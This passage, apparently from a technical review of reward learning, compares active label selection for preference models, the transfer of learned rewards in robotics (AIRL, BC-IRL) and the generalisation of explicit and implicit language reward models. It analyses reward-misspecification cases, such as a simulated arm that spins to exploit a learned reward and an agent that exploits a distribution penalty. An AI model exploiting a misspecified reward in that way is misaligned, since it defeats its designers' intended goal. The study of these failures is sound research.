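| Unlock a door | 5,000 | 66% | 80% |
| | 2,500 | 64% | 80% |
| Open a door | 4,000 | 100% | 100% |
| | 2,000 | 90% | 100% |

In all four tasks, PEBBLE with the bonus and half the labels did at least as well as plain PEBBLE with all the labels. But the differences are uncertain. In the sweeping task with 10,000 labels, plain PEBBLE's 80 percent success rate has a standard deviation of 40 percentage points, which is what four perfect runs and one complete failure would give. The improvement to 100 percent may therefore be due to a single run.

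A bonus for disagreement can also attract the agent to noise. *UBP2* (2026), a planning method with a similar aim, therefore uses a measure for its reward model that separates epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. Outside simulation, a more practical problem is that a robot given a bonus for visiting unfamiliar ground learns about hazards such as lava by entering them. ReQueST was designed to avoid this.

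### Choosing which texts to compare

Unfamiliar text is much safer to produce than unfamiliar robot behaviour, and a language model can write many candidate responses with little compute. Dwaracherla and colleagues used an epistemic neural network to choose pairs from such candidates, and found that exploration guided by uncertainty could significantly improve the reward model. They kept the language model fixed, so the reward model didn't have to adapt to a changing policy.

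Choosing many questions at once can also waste labels, because the most uncertain questions may all be about the same thing. For the robot's linear head, one comparison between a step in lava and no step reduces the uncertainty about lava from 1 to 0.71. The tenth such comparison reduces it only from 0.32 to 0.30, and that label could have been used for a different question. To avoid this redundancy, *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* (2024) introduces BAL-PM, which selects pairs with high epistemic uncertainty and favors prompts that are spread out in the language model's feature space. The paper reports that this substantially reduces the feedback needed and beats other Bayesian selection rules. However, BAL-PM relies heavily on the quality of those features, and the paper leaves training policies on the resulting reward models to future work.

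*D-optimal design*, a classical statistical method, deals with repetition by choosing the questions that most increase the determinant of H. After the 99 lava-free comparisons in the earlier example, H has 100 and 1 on its diagonal, so its determinant is 100. Another comparison whose options differ by a metre of progress would raise this to 101, while one whose options differ by a step in lava would raise it to 200. Each further lava comparison adds another 100, a shrinking proportion of the total. *Reviving The Classics* (2025) applied D-optimal design to reward models built on language-model features, where the method consistently outperformed the alternatives with batches of 125 to 1,000 labels. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review of the statistics of the field, cautions that such methods often rely on local approximations to a nonlinear reward model, and that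 researchers haven't fully studied how good those approximations are.

*Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (2025) used active selection to train a *process reward model*, which judges each step of a solution instead of the whole answer. With half the annotation budget, the model matched the result of training on all the data, reaching an F1 score (a measure that combines precision and recall) of 0.673 on the benchmark ProcessBench. This was only 3.3 percent better than random selection with the same budget, so much of the saving was available without any uncertainty estimate.

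### Twenty thousand labels instead of 200,000

The largest reported saving comes from Google DeepMind's *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, which trained the language model and the reward model together. The researchers started with a nine-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma language model that had not yet learned from preferences. They used 200,000 prompts for training, 1,000 for tuning and 1,000 for evaluation, covering subjects such as writing, coding and mathematics. A reward model based on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro replaced the human judges. It scored the two responses to each prompt, turned the scores into a Bradley-Terry probability and picked the preferred response at random according to that probability.

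The most efficient algorithm processes prompts in batches of 64. For each prompt:

1. The current language model writes 16 responses.
2. Each of 100 reward functions predicts the probability that a person would prefer one response to another, for every possible pair. The functions are small heads on one backbone.
3. The pair with the greatest variance in these probabilities goes to the simulated judge.

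After each batch, the labels update the main reward model, including its backbone, and then the 100 heads. The language model then takes a training step, and the updated version generates the next batch of responses.

The paper illustrates the selection with a prompt to classify a comment about drinking water as positive or negative. The pair with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which mean the same thing. The pair with the highest variance was "positive" and "Neutral.", which differ in meaning.

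The researchers measured success as the average probability the simulated judge assigned to the trained model's response beating the starting model's. With fewer than 20,000 labels, the algorithm matched an offline method that used 200,000. The offline method collects all its labels on responses from the starting model, then trains the reward model and finally the language model.

### How much of the saving comes from uncertainty?

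The tenfold saving combines two changes, training online and choosing questions by uncertainty. Comparison with an intermediate algorithm, online RLHF, separates their effects. Like the uncertainty-guided version, online RLHF updates both models after every batch and generates 16 responses per prompt, but it sends a random two of them to the judge. The only other difference is that the reward model's head is linear in online RLHF and has hidden layers in the uncertainty-guided version. The researchers report that hidden layers didn't help the other algorithms, so the gap between these two is a fair measure of what choosing by uncertainty contributes.

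In the paper's curves, online RLHF does much better than offline RLHF, and adding uncertainty estimates gives another large improvement. The researchers call both gains enormous but give a number only for the two combined, a tenfold reduction in labels. A developer who already collects labels online should therefore expect a smaller reduction from adding uncertainty estimates.

Some of online RLHF's improvement over offline RLHF may come from better policy training rather than better labels. Offline RLHF trains the language model on random pairs of responses, while online RLHF also uses the highest- and lowest-scoring of the 16 responses. Online RLHF also adds a small positive constant, called an *affirmative nudge*, to every training signal. Without it, the win rate of earlier online algorithms collapsed after a number of batches.

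Offline RLHF is also a weak baseline, since developers often refresh their data with a newer model. The paper's periodic method does this, but only every 400 batches, or 25,600 labels, so it is still using its first model at the 20,000 labels in the headline comparison.

The abstract also projects that one million labels would match one billion labels offline, a thousandfold saving. This comes from fitting a curve to each method's win rate w after n labels,

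$$w(n)=1-\tfrac12\,(n/a)^{-b},$$

with a and b chosen separately for each method. The offline measurements stop at 200,000 labels, so the projection extends them by a factor of 5,000. Going from a tenfold saving at 20,000 labels to a thousandfold saving at a million requires the exponent b to be about 2.2 times as large for the uncertainty-guided method as for the offline one. If the true ratio were 1.8, the saving at a million labels would be about 230-fold. The projection is therefore very sensitive to small errors in the fit, and it also assumes that both curves keep their shape.

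Another reason for caution is that the judge was simulated, and its choices follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. As with a gold reward model, its biases can't count as errors. People may also find the pairs chosen for high variance harder to judge than random ones. The experiment is good evidence that using uncertainty to choose pairs can reduce the number of labels needed in familiar conditions. But the evaluation prompts came from the same randomly ordered pool as the training prompts, so it didn't test whether the reward model or the policy is more robust to new kinds of prompts.

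DPO training can also include an exploration bonus like the one for robots, as Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) show in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They calculate the bonus with essentially the same formula as the linear head's uncertainty, so it is large for pairs that differ in ways past comparisons hardly covered. The bonus is meant to keep the policy from dropping a kind of response after a few unlucky judgements. They report better sample efficiency than several strong baselines.

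### Where random selection does as well

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found almost no benefit from active selection in online DPO. The experiments used four language models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, and several automated judges in place of people. The selection rule first picks the prompts on which the language model's own responses have the highest entropy, then the pairs of responses with the largest difference in predicted reward. The table shows how often the trained model beat its starting point on prompts that test harmlessness, averaged over three seeds.

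| Judge | Language model | Random selection | Active selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork reward model | Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 77.1% | 72.7% |
| | Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 60.9% | 61.5% |
| | Gemma, 2 billion | 73.6% | 72.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 85.5% | 78.5% |
| | Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 85.1% | 66.4% |
| | Gemma, 2 billion | 68.5% | 65.1% |

Active selection did have one advantage, which was that with two weaker judges it prevented the collapse in general abilities that random selection sometimes caused in the Gemma model. A study that measures label efficiency by win rate alone could miss such a collapse. In one run, the Gemma model was giving an empty response to every sampled prompt by the end, yet its win rate was above 70 percent.

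Oh and colleagues suggest that a modern language model's responses are already varied and relevant enough for random pairs to be informative. But their rule also measures something other than uncertainty about the reward. A request for a poem has high entropy because many good poems are possible, regardless of how well the reward model can score them. And a large difference in predicted reward means the reward model is already confident about which response is better. The rule could therefore favour comparisons like the second row of the lava table, where every plausible reward function makes the same confident prediction. The result is evidence against this rule, but it is little evidence against selection by ensemble disagreement, which the study didn't test.

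Gleave and Irving's null result on summaries is harder to dismiss, because one of their rules did use ensemble disagreement. Possible explanations include the narrow task and the fixed set of summaries, neither of which applies to *Efficient Exploration at Scale*. An experiment that changed these one at a time would show which matters.

Active selection also takes longer to run. In experiments by Oh and colleagues, a cycle of selection and training took 181 seconds with active selection, compared with 9 seconds with random selection. When an automated judge supplies the labels, labeling more random pairs would probably take less time than selecting pairs actively. If each label takes an expert half an hour, three minutes of computing is worthwhile even if it saves only a few labels.

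### Handing uncertain comparisons to a stronger judge

Researchers can also use uncertainty to choose what judges a response during policy training. Xu and colleagues send the uncertain comparisons to DeepSeek-R1, a language model that reasons at length before judging.

Their reward model is Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, trained on 6,766 human comparisons. It reads both responses together and predicts the difference in reward, so there are no arbitrary offsets to confuse the uncertainty estimate. This is enough for policy training, because their algorithm only needs to know how much better a response is than the other responses to the same prompt. The uncertainty is

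$$u=\sqrt{1+\lambda\,\phi^\top\Sigma\,\phi},$$

where φ is a feature vector for the pair and Σ is the inverse of a matrix built from the training pairs, as in the Laplace approximation. It grows as a pair becomes less like the training data. Whenever u is above a threshold, DeepSeek-R1's verdict replaces the prediction. A near-tie between familiar responses has a low u and stays with the reward model, since a second opinion would add little if people themselves are divided.

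The table compares this with sending the same number of random pairs, on two benchmarks for reward models.

| Benchmark | Share sent to the judge | Accuracy, uncertain pairs sent | Accuracy, random pairs sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | None | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| | 9.2% | 89.2% | 87.5% |
| | 42.5% | 91.6% | 89.1% |
| | All | 92.3% | 92.3% |
| RM-Bench | None | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| | 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
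| | 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% |
| | All | 88.1% | 88.1% |

On RewardBench, the judge added 4.3 of the 5 available percentage points while evaluating fewer than half the pairs. On the harder RM-Bench, it added 13.9 of 20.1, so a good share of the reward model's mistakes were among pairs where its estimated uncertainty was relatively low.

The judge takes longer over uncertain pairs, so the number of calls slightly understates the time used when pairs are selected by uncertainty. Sending the judge 42.5 percent of RewardBench took 609 seconds for uncertain pairs and 541 seconds for random ones. Using no judge took 107 seconds, and sending every pair took 1,113 seconds. Selection by uncertainty still saved time, reaching 89.2 percent accuracy in 245 seconds, while random selection took 541 seconds to reach 89.1 percent.

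The benefit for trained policies was smaller. Xu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 on about 20,000 prompts and tested it on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests. Its win rate was 28.1 percent with the reward model alone and 29.8 percent when they sent the most uncertain 18 percent of pairs to the judge. Sending a similar number of random pairs gave 28.5 percent. But sending 6 percent of pairs at random gave 26.5 percent, worse than not using the judge at all. Either mixing two sources of reward can do harm, or the results vary between training runs by about as much as the reported gain.

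The system doesn't retrain the reward model on the judge's verdicts, so it needs another verdict whenever a similar pair comes up. Xu and colleagues suggest adding this retraining, which would turn the system into full active learning. They also suggest sending the most uncertain pairs to people, whose answers would cover responses that the original comparisons missed.

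## Which built-in assumptions carry a reward function to a new environment?

People can label only the situations that a person or an algorithm has selected for labeling. In all other situations, the reward comes from assumptions that designers built into the reward model, intentionally or not. A network's architecture already determines how it extrapolates beyond the range of its data. Designers can add other assumptions, such as that the reward depends on where a robot is and not on which way it turned to get there. Control and robotics are good fields for testing these assumptions because researchers can move a wall or disable a robot's legs, then train a new agent on the previously learned reward.

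### Straight lines beyond the data

Leike and colleagues warned in 2018 that common networks extrapolate linearly. They do so because they are built from *rectified linear units*. Each unit outputs max(0, z), where z is a weighted sum of its inputs, so its graph is two straight lines joined at a kink. A network of these units also consists of straight pieces, with a finite number of kinks. Past the last kink in any direction, the reward follows a straight line.

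Suppose a robot arm's training data include joint speeds x of up to two turns per second, and the faster movements happen to look better. The following three functions give identical rewards at 0, 1 and 2 turns per second:

$$r_1=\max(0,x)-\tfrac12\max(0,x-1),\qquad r_2=2\,(1-2^{-x}),\qquad r_3=x\cdot 0.75^{\,x-1}.$$

| Turns per second | r₁, piecewise linear | r₂, levels off | r₃, fades away |
|---|---|---|---|
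| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 3 | 1.94 | 1.58 |
| 10 | 5.5 | 2.00 | 0.75 |
| 100 | 50.5 | 2.00 | 0.00 |

If touching the target is worth 3 points and the arm can't touch it while spinning, then under r₁ the arm does better by spinning at any speed above five turns per second. Under r₂ and r₃, the arm always does better by touching the target, because spinning is worth at most 2 and 1.7 points, respectively.

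A bound limits the damage from a wrong slope but doesn't correct the slope. If the target were worth only 1.8 points, an arm trained on r₂ would also spin, at any speed above 3.3 turns per second. The bounded functions would also be wrong for a running robot whose owner wants as much speed as possible. The right function depends on the task and can't be determined from the data, which cover only 0 to 2 turns per second.

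This happened in a simulated task from Tien and colleagues, where a two-joint arm had to reach a target. Their reward models used a variant of the rectified linear unit. In the training data, high joint speed went with high reward slightly more often than not, and the learned reward had a small positive slope in joint speed. The trained arm folded up and spun very fast. Its learned reward was 45.0, compared with 3.4 for a policy that reached for the target, but its true reward was far lower (−42.7 against −5.6). In the feeding task, the slope of the learned reward stayed nearly constant past the mouth, where a correct reward would change direction.

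### A reward that works on only one map

A reward function can also be right about every path in training and fail because the *dynamics* change, meaning the rules that determine which state follows an action. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trace this failure to *potential-based shaping*. Take any function Φ of the state, and add its discounted change to the reward:

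$$\hat r(s,a,s')=r(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s),$$

where s′ is the next state and γ the discount factor. Along a path, each Φ(s′) cancels against the Φ(s) of the following step, and only the value at the start remains. Every path from the same start therefore gains or loses the same amount, and the best policy stays the same. An expert's demonstrations can't show which Φ, if any, is in the reward.

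Suppose a robot stands at a fork where one branch leads to a charging station worth 10 points, the other leads to a dead end worth nothing, and the episode ends at either one. Let γ be 1, and let Φ be the total reward still to come, which is 10 at the fork, 10 at the charger and 0 at the dead end. If the charger is on the left, the shaped reward is 0 + 10 − 10 = 0 for turning left and 0 + 0 − 10 = −10 for turning right. Arriving adds nothing in either case, since the charger's 10 points cancel against its Φ. A model that stores these values by action therefore has a total of 0 for left and −10 for right.

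| Map | Turn | True total | Learned total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, charger on the left | Left | 10 | 0 |
| | Right | 0 | −10 |
| New, charger on the right | Left | 0 | 0 |
| | Right | 10 | −10 |

On the training map, the learned totals are the true ones minus 10. On the new map, the learned reward still favours turning left because it rewards copying the expert's turns, so the robot drives into the dead end.

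### Separating the goal from the route

Fu and colleagues' method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), trains a policy against a *discriminator*, a network that estimates the probability that a step came from the expert and not from the policy. The discriminator has a prescribed form:

$$D=\frac{e^{f}}{e^{f}+\pi(a\mid s)},\qquad f(s,s')=\underbrace{g(s)}_{\text{reward}}+\underbrace{\gamma\,h(s')-h(s)}_{\text{shaping}}.$$

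The two networks g and h depend only on states. Training alternates between improving the discriminator and updating the policy to raise log D − log(1 − D), which equals f − log π(a|s). When the policy matches the expert, the discriminator's best output is D = ½, so f must equal log π(a|s). Under the assumed model of the expert, log π(a|s) is the *advantage* of an action, which is the action's value minus the value of the state in which the expert takes it.

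With an unrestricted f(s, a), the learned reward would be this advantage, and the robot would fail at the fork. AIRL instead splits f into two parts, g and h. When each action has only one possible outcome, the advantage equals r(s) + γV(s′) − V(s), where V is the optimal value of a state, so training can fit g to the reward and h to V. The designer then discards h and trains a new policy on g.

Under the theorem, g then equals the true reward plus a constant, provided that the expert behaves as the model assumes, actions have deterministic outcomes, and the true reward depends on the state alone. Many tasks violate the last condition because their reward penalizes effort, which depends on the action. The arm task of Tien and colleagues, for example, subtracts the squared force at the joints from the reward.

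The theorem also requires a chain of links between any two states in the training environment, where two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step. A robot that has to step to an adjacent square of a chessboard on every move fails this condition, because it alternates between black and white and no chain joins the two colors. A bonus of 5 points on every white square would add the same amount to all its paths from a given start, so no demonstration could reveal the bonus. A new robot that could stand still could collect it forever by staying on a white square. If the training robot could also stand still, the condition would hold.

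Fu and colleagues also state a converse, that a reward must depend only on the state to transfer to all dynamics, but this is too strong. If the robot's model stored −10 for arriving at the dead end instead of for turning right, its shaping would cancel on the new map too, and the robot would find the charger. The harm comes from attaching the shaping to an action whose result can change.

### Moved walls and disabled legs

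The researchers tested transfer in three settings. In small random environments with 16 states, the state-only version recovered the true reward, and a policy trained on that reward was optimal after they replaced the dynamics. A version with rewards for state-action pairs did only slightly better than random behaviour.

In a maze, a wall forced the agent to go around on the left during training and on the right during the test. Only AIRL with a state-only reward reached the goal consistently. The state-action versions rewarded the old route, which the wall now blocked.

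In the hardest test, a simulated four-legged robot learned from demonstrations of running, and then the researchers shrank and disabled its two front legs. A new policy trained on AIRL's state-only reward turned the robot to face forwards and crawled with the hind legs. It scored 130.3 on average over five runs, only about two-fifths of the 315.5 scored by a policy trained on the true reward. A policy copied directly from the demonstrations by another adversarial method, GAIL, scored −58.8 and didn't move forwards. The learned reward therefore carried over the goal of moving forwards.

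Assuming that the reward depends only on the state also lowers performance when the environment doesn't change. On HalfCheetah in its original environment, AIRL scored 1,840 with a state-action reward and 892 with a state-only one. On the intact four-legged robot, the drop was smaller, from 1,239 to 1,089. A designer who doesn't expect the dynamics to change would do better without the restriction.

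### Judging a reward by the policy it trains

AIRL's theorem describes what training converges to, but real training uses a limited number of demonstrations. Szot, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found in *BC-IRL* that this limit matters even when the dynamics stay the same. They gave AIRL four demonstrations of a point moving to a goal at the centre of a square. The learned reward was high along the four paths, which formed an X, and uniformly low elsewhere, so an agent that starts between the arms gets little indication of which way to go.

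Methods like AIRL raise the reward on the expert's steps and lower it on the policy's own. BC-IRL instead adjusts the reward so that a policy trained on it imitates the expert better. Each round has three steps:

1. The current policy acts in the environment, and a reinforcement learning update improves it under the current reward.
2. The algorithm measures the squared difference between the updated policy's actions and the expert's actions in the demonstrated states.
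3. It differentiates this error through the policy update and changes the reward to reduce it.

Suppose the policy's action is 0, the expert's is 1, and an update shifts the action by half the slope of the reward. With a slope of 1, the updated action is 0.5. A larger slope would move it closer to the expert's action, so the algorithm increases the slope. Since the policy explores while it learns, the reward also needs a useful slope in states that don't appear in the demonstrations.

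On the point task, BC-IRL learned a reward shaped like a bowl around the goal. New policies trained from starting points outside the original range ended an average of 0.04 from the goal with BC-IRL's reward and 0.53 with AIRL's, although AIRL's results varied so widely that the standard error exceeded the average. With three times as much training, the distance fell to 0.08 with AIRL's reward. AIRL's reward did peak near the goal, so the problem was largely a lack of guidance on the way there.

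A larger test used a simulated robot arm with seven joints. In the 100 demonstrations, the arm reached for points inside a cube with 20-centimetre sides, and the test goals came from larger cubes. The table shows success rates over three runs for new policies trained on the learned rewards and for the original policies without further training.

| Side of the test cube | New policy, BC-IRL reward | New policy, AIRL reward | Original BC-IRL policy | Original AIRL policy |
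|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 cm | 100% | 96% | 94% | 89% |
| 40 cm | 100% | 94% | 70% | 57% |
| 55 cm | 76% | 34% | 48% | 38% |

The largest cube has about 21 times the volume of the training cube. At that size, using AIRL's reward worked no better than reusing its policy. AIRL and BC-IRL both used state-only rewards, so the architecture doesn't explain the gap between them. BC-IRL's 76 percent varied by 16 percentage points between runs, but a second test that left out the training region gave almost the same result (78 against 34 percent).

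New starting states and new dynamics are different obstacles to transfer. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a change of starting state is harmless with perfect knowledge of the expert's behaviour. If a learned reward has the right optimal policies from every reachable state, it keeps them wherever the agent starts. AIRL's trouble with new starts and goals must then come from limited data and training, and a better training objective can help. A change of dynamics remains a problem even with unlimited demonstrations. Szot and colleagues tested new starts and goals but not new dynamics, so their results don't show that BC-IRL would do better with a disabled leg.

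### Accurate models that rely on the wrong inputs

The strongest evidence against relying on a network's default assumptions comes from Tien and colleagues. Their reward models had good test accuracy, but the policies trained on them were bad. To find out why, the researchers varied the conditions, starting with the amount of data. Each cell of the table gives the accuracy on unseen comparisons, followed by the success rate of the trained policy.

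| Comparisons | Reaching | Feeding | Scratching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 780 | 93.9%, 4.0% | 89.1%, 5.7% | 86.9%, 0.0% |
| 7,140 | 96.2%, 5.3% | 96.0%, 43.7% | 91.8%, 0.3% |
| 52,326 | 96.6%, 10.0% | 97.6%, 60.3% | 92.8%, 1.3% |

Using 67 times as many comparisons helped a lot on the feeding task but hardly at all on the other two. All the comparisons came from the same kind of trajectory, so the extra ones added little information about the states that the trained policies reached.

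In the reaching task, 8 of the 13 inputs had no effect on the true reward, including the joint speeds that led to the spinning. Performance rose almost linearly as the researchers removed these inputs, and removing all of them improved it drastically. Removing inputs is a very simple inductive bias, since a reward model can't respond to an input it doesn't receive. Removing irrelevant inputs didn't help with feeding, because the model misused a relevant one, the distance between spoon and mouth.

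Removing the wrong input can be just as harmful. When the researchers hid the state of the food from the reward model, a robot trained on the learned reward moved the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. It succeeded in 4 percent of attempts, compared with 97 percent in the same test when the reward model received all the relevant inputs. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded in 99 percent without observing the food. Learning a reward may therefore require inputs that the robot does not need to perform the task.

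Larger networks didn't reliably help. Performance improved steadily with network size only in the feeding task with the largest dataset. In the reaching task with the same amount of data, it first rose and then fell below that of the smallest network, and with 780 comparisons larger networks did worse. To see why, the researchers compared a network with hidden layers of 128 and 64 units with one that had three layers of 256, using EPIC, a measure of the distance between two reward functions that is unaffected by differences such as shaping. The larger network was closer to the true reward on the training states (0.210 against 0.233) but further from it on the states its own policy visited (0.707 against 0.598).

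Label noise had the same effect. A simulated judge occasionally preferred the worse trajectory, mislabelling fewer than 3 percent of the pairs. In the feeding task, the reward learned from these labels was closer to the true reward on the training states than one learned from perfect labels, but further from it on the states the policy visited. A developer who chose between reward models by test accuracy could easily pick the wrong one.

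Tien and colleagues also tried penalising the policy for leaving the training distribution, a method similar to the KL penalty used for language models. Performance got even worse because the agent learned to exploit the penalty too.

### Giving the model the right feature

None of the remedies so far enabled the robot to scratch, including more data, a larger network, perfect labels, the removal of irrelevant inputs and full information about the relevant ones. To scratch, the tool has to touch the itch, move a minimum distance from its last point of contact and stay below a maximum force. The network received all of these quantities and could in principle have combined them, but it relied on simpler correlations that involved a few variables and held throughout most trajectories.

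The researchers then added a single input that indicated whether the robot had just made a scratching motion, and performance increased drastically. HalfCheetah also suggests that it helps to give the network the relevant feature directly. Its true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, which the network already receives as an input. With 7,140 comparisons or more, the learned and true rewards largely matched on which policies were good.

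Tien and colleagues therefore recommend research on teaching a model high-level features, citing a 2021 method by Bobu and colleagues. Such features could reduce the number of labels needed. If the lava robot already has a feature for the heat of the ground, it can learn a negative weight for heat from comparisons that involve hot pipes, and that weight applies to lava even if no comparison includes lava. But the feature has to capture why the ground is dangerous. A robot with a heat feature would still walk into deep water, because comparisons that involve hot pipes provide no information about that danger.

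The scratching experiment is limited evidence for such methods because the researchers wrote the feature by hand, with full knowledge of the true reward. A feature-learning method would have to learn that feature with human help. The experiment measures how much a correct feature helps, but not how many labels people would need to provide to teach one.

### What a correct assumption guarantees

Skalse and Abate give a general framework for these questions. Inverse reinforcement learning needs a *behavioural model* f, which is an assumption about how an expert with reward R behaves. The expert actually follows a different rule g, so with unlimited data the learner finds a reward R_H for which f(R_H) = g(R*), where R* is the true reward. The model f is *robust* to this mistake if every such R_H is equivalent to R*, for instance in having the same optimal policies.

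The common assumption that experts always act optimally isn't robust to even occasional mistakes. An expert who sometimes turns the wrong way at the fork would lead the learner to rate both turns as equally good. A *Boltzmann-rational* model assumes that every action is possible but better actions are more likely. It still yields the right optimal policies if the expert takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often.

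No standard model is robust to a wrong assumption about the dynamics or the discount factor. Suppose a person chooses a snack now over a meal two steps away, and halves the value of a reward for each step of delay. The meal could be worth up to four snacks. A learner that assumes a discount factor of 0.9 infers that the meal is worth at most 1.23 snacks, since 0.9² is 0.81. If the meal is worth three snacks, a robot using the learned reward may choose the snack even when both are equally close. Skalse and Abate prove only that exact agreement can fail, and they expect small errors in the discount factor to do less harm.

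If the reward can be any function, the standard models can't guarantee that it will transfer to different dynamics. AIRL's theorem avoids this problem by allowing only rewards that depend on the state alone. Restricting the set of possible rewards can rule out those that fit the demonstrations but fail in other environments.

Skalse and Abate sketch how such a restriction would work as an inductive bias. Suppose the true reward belongs to a set of likely rewards with probability 1 − δ, and the learner always returns a member of that set if one fits the data. If the behavioural model is robust within the set, the learned reward is equivalent to the true one with probability at least 1 − δ. For example, the set might contain all *sparse* rewards, which are zero in nearly every situation. If 95 percent of the tasks in a domain have sparse rewards, a learner that returns a sparse reward whenever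 one fits the data would be right at least 95 percent of the time.

The argument needs a set of reward functions that is large enough to include the true one but small enough to exclude wrong ones. A smaller set is more likely to leave out the true reward, and then the guarantee doesn't apply. For example, if the set only includes rewards with a lava weight below −0.5, the lava robot always takes the detour, even in worlds where lava is harmless.

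A general preference for simple explanations is not enough. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* cites an impossibility result by Armstrong and Mindermann, which shows that a learner that infers the reward and the behavioural model together, and looks for the simplest combination, always faces degenerate solutions that fit the behaviour. For example, any behaviour can be explained as that of a perfectly rational person who wants only to perform the actions they performed.

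### The average of all rewards that fit

If a designer has no further assumptions, the learner still has to choose among the rewards that fit the demonstrations. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, argue that picking any one is too optimistic and that preparing for the worst one can be too conservative. They choose the policy that does best on average across these rewards. As in inverse reward design, this is the same as planning with the average reward, which they call the *centroid*.

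Averaging over rewards requires choosing how much weight each one gets. Lazzati and Metelli show that the obvious choice, treating all rewards between −1 and 1 as equally likely, makes some policies more likely than others to be optimal before any demonstrations are seen. They construct a different set of rewards, with limits on the resulting values and advantages, under which every deterministic policy is equally likely to be optimal in the training environment.

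The centroid of the rewards that fit then has a remarkably simple form. For an expert who always acts optimally, it is

$$r(s,a)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if the expert takes action } a \text{ in state } s,\\ 0 & \text{if the expert visits } s \text{ and takes another action,}\end{cases}$$

and in states that the expert never visits, all actions get the same reward. For an expert who chooses at random with unequal probabilities, one version of the centroid is log π(a|s), so an action that the expert takes 90 percent of the time gets −0.11 and one that they take 10 percent of the time gets −2.30. Both can be estimated from demonstrations alone, without a model of the environment.

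This formula describes the degenerate person from the impossibility result, who wants only to repeat their own actions. At the fork, it rewards the robot for turning left, whatever now lies there. The same behaviour appeared in simulations, where the expert moved right for a few steps in a 10 by 10 grid and stopped. Lazzati and Metelli then reversed the controls, so that the action "right" moved the agent left. The policy based on the centroid largely replayed the expert's actions and so moved left.

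The agent went the wrong way if the expert was heading for a place on the right, but it did well if the expert cared about the actions themselves. The simulations don't score the policies against a true reward, so they can't show whether it failed. A designer who knows that the goal is a place can rule out a reward for the actions in advance by making the reward depend on the state alone, as AIRL does.

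## Which design choices help language reward models generalise?

In robotics, designers choose the inputs to a reward function and can restrict its form. A language reward model usually starts as a pretrained language model, so most of its inductive bias comes from pretraining. Later design choices, such as the type of head and the training loss, determine how much of the pretrained knowledge the reward model keeps.

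### What the backbone contributes

Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, trained a small nonlinear head on a frozen backbone, a two-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma. The reward model was right on 63.9 percent of held-out pairs from the same source after training on 40,000 comparisons, and on 63.8 percent after training on 400,000. When training could also change the backbone, the larger dataset raised accuracy from 68.8 to 72.1 percent. More labels therefore couldn't make up for the limits of the frozen features.

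Fine-tuning the backbone helps the reward model fit its training comparisons, but it can damage features the model needs for other text. How well the model generalises also depends on how the reward is calculated.

### Two rewards from one language model

An *explicit* reward model applies a linear head u to the hidden vector h(x, y) that the backbone computes for a prompt x and a response y. An *implicit* reward model has no extra head. It uses the reward behind DPO, which measures how much more probable a response has become than under the reference model:

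$$r_{\text{explicit}}=u^\top h(x,y),\qquad r_{\text{implicit}}=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues trained explicit and implicit reward models from the same language models, with the same data and the same Bradley-Terry loss. To explain why the two kinds generalise differently, the researchers worked out how a single training step changes the reward of a response outside the training data.

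Suppose the backbone stays fixed. For an explicit reward model, a step on a chosen response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻ changes the reward of another response ȳ to a prompt x̄ by

$$\Delta r=c\;h(\bar x,\bar y)^\top\big(h(x,y^+)-h(x,y^-)\big),\qquad c>0.$$

The reward rises if the new response's vector is more like the chosen response's vector than the rejected one's. The words affect the reward only through the vectors, and pretrained vectors tend to represent meaning.

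An implicit reward model depends on the words more directly. For responses of one word, the model's score for a word y is U_yᵀh(x), where U_y is that word's own row of output weights. The difference between two rewards is then

$$r(y^+)-r(y^-)=\beta\,(U_{y^+}-U_{y^-})^\top h(x)+\text{constant},$$

so the training step changes only the rows of the two words in the pair.

Suppose a prompt asks whether the model agrees with a statement, and people prefer "yes" to "no". The words "certainly" and "nope" don't appear in training. The backbone represents "yes" as (1, 0), "certainly" as (0.9, 0.4), "no" as (−1, 0) and "nope" as (−0.9, 0.4). At first, the language model gives "yes" and "no" a probability of 40 percent each and the other two 10 percent each. Training then moves the explicit head's weights from (0, 0) to (1, 0). In the implicit model, training raises the score of "yes" by 1 and lowers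 the score of "no" by 1. With β = 1, the rewards are as follows.

| Response | In the training data | Explicit reward | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "yes" | Yes | 1.0 | 0.64 |
| "no" | Yes | −1.0 | −1.36 |
| "certainly" | No | 0.9 | −0.36 |
| "nope" | No | −0.9 | −0.36 |

The implicit rewards of "certainly" and "nope" fall by the same amount because "yes" takes up more of the total probability, so the model can't distinguish the two unfamiliar words. Razin and colleagues prove that, for one-word responses and a fixed backbone, an implicit reward model's accuracy on pairs of unseen words stays at exactly 50 percent however long it trains.

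The reward model can do worse than guessing on longer responses. If "yes" follows the opening words of a chosen response, training makes "yes" more likely in that position and alternatives such as "certainly" less likely. Training also makes alternatives such as "nope" more likely when it lowers the probability of "no" after the opening words of a rejected response.

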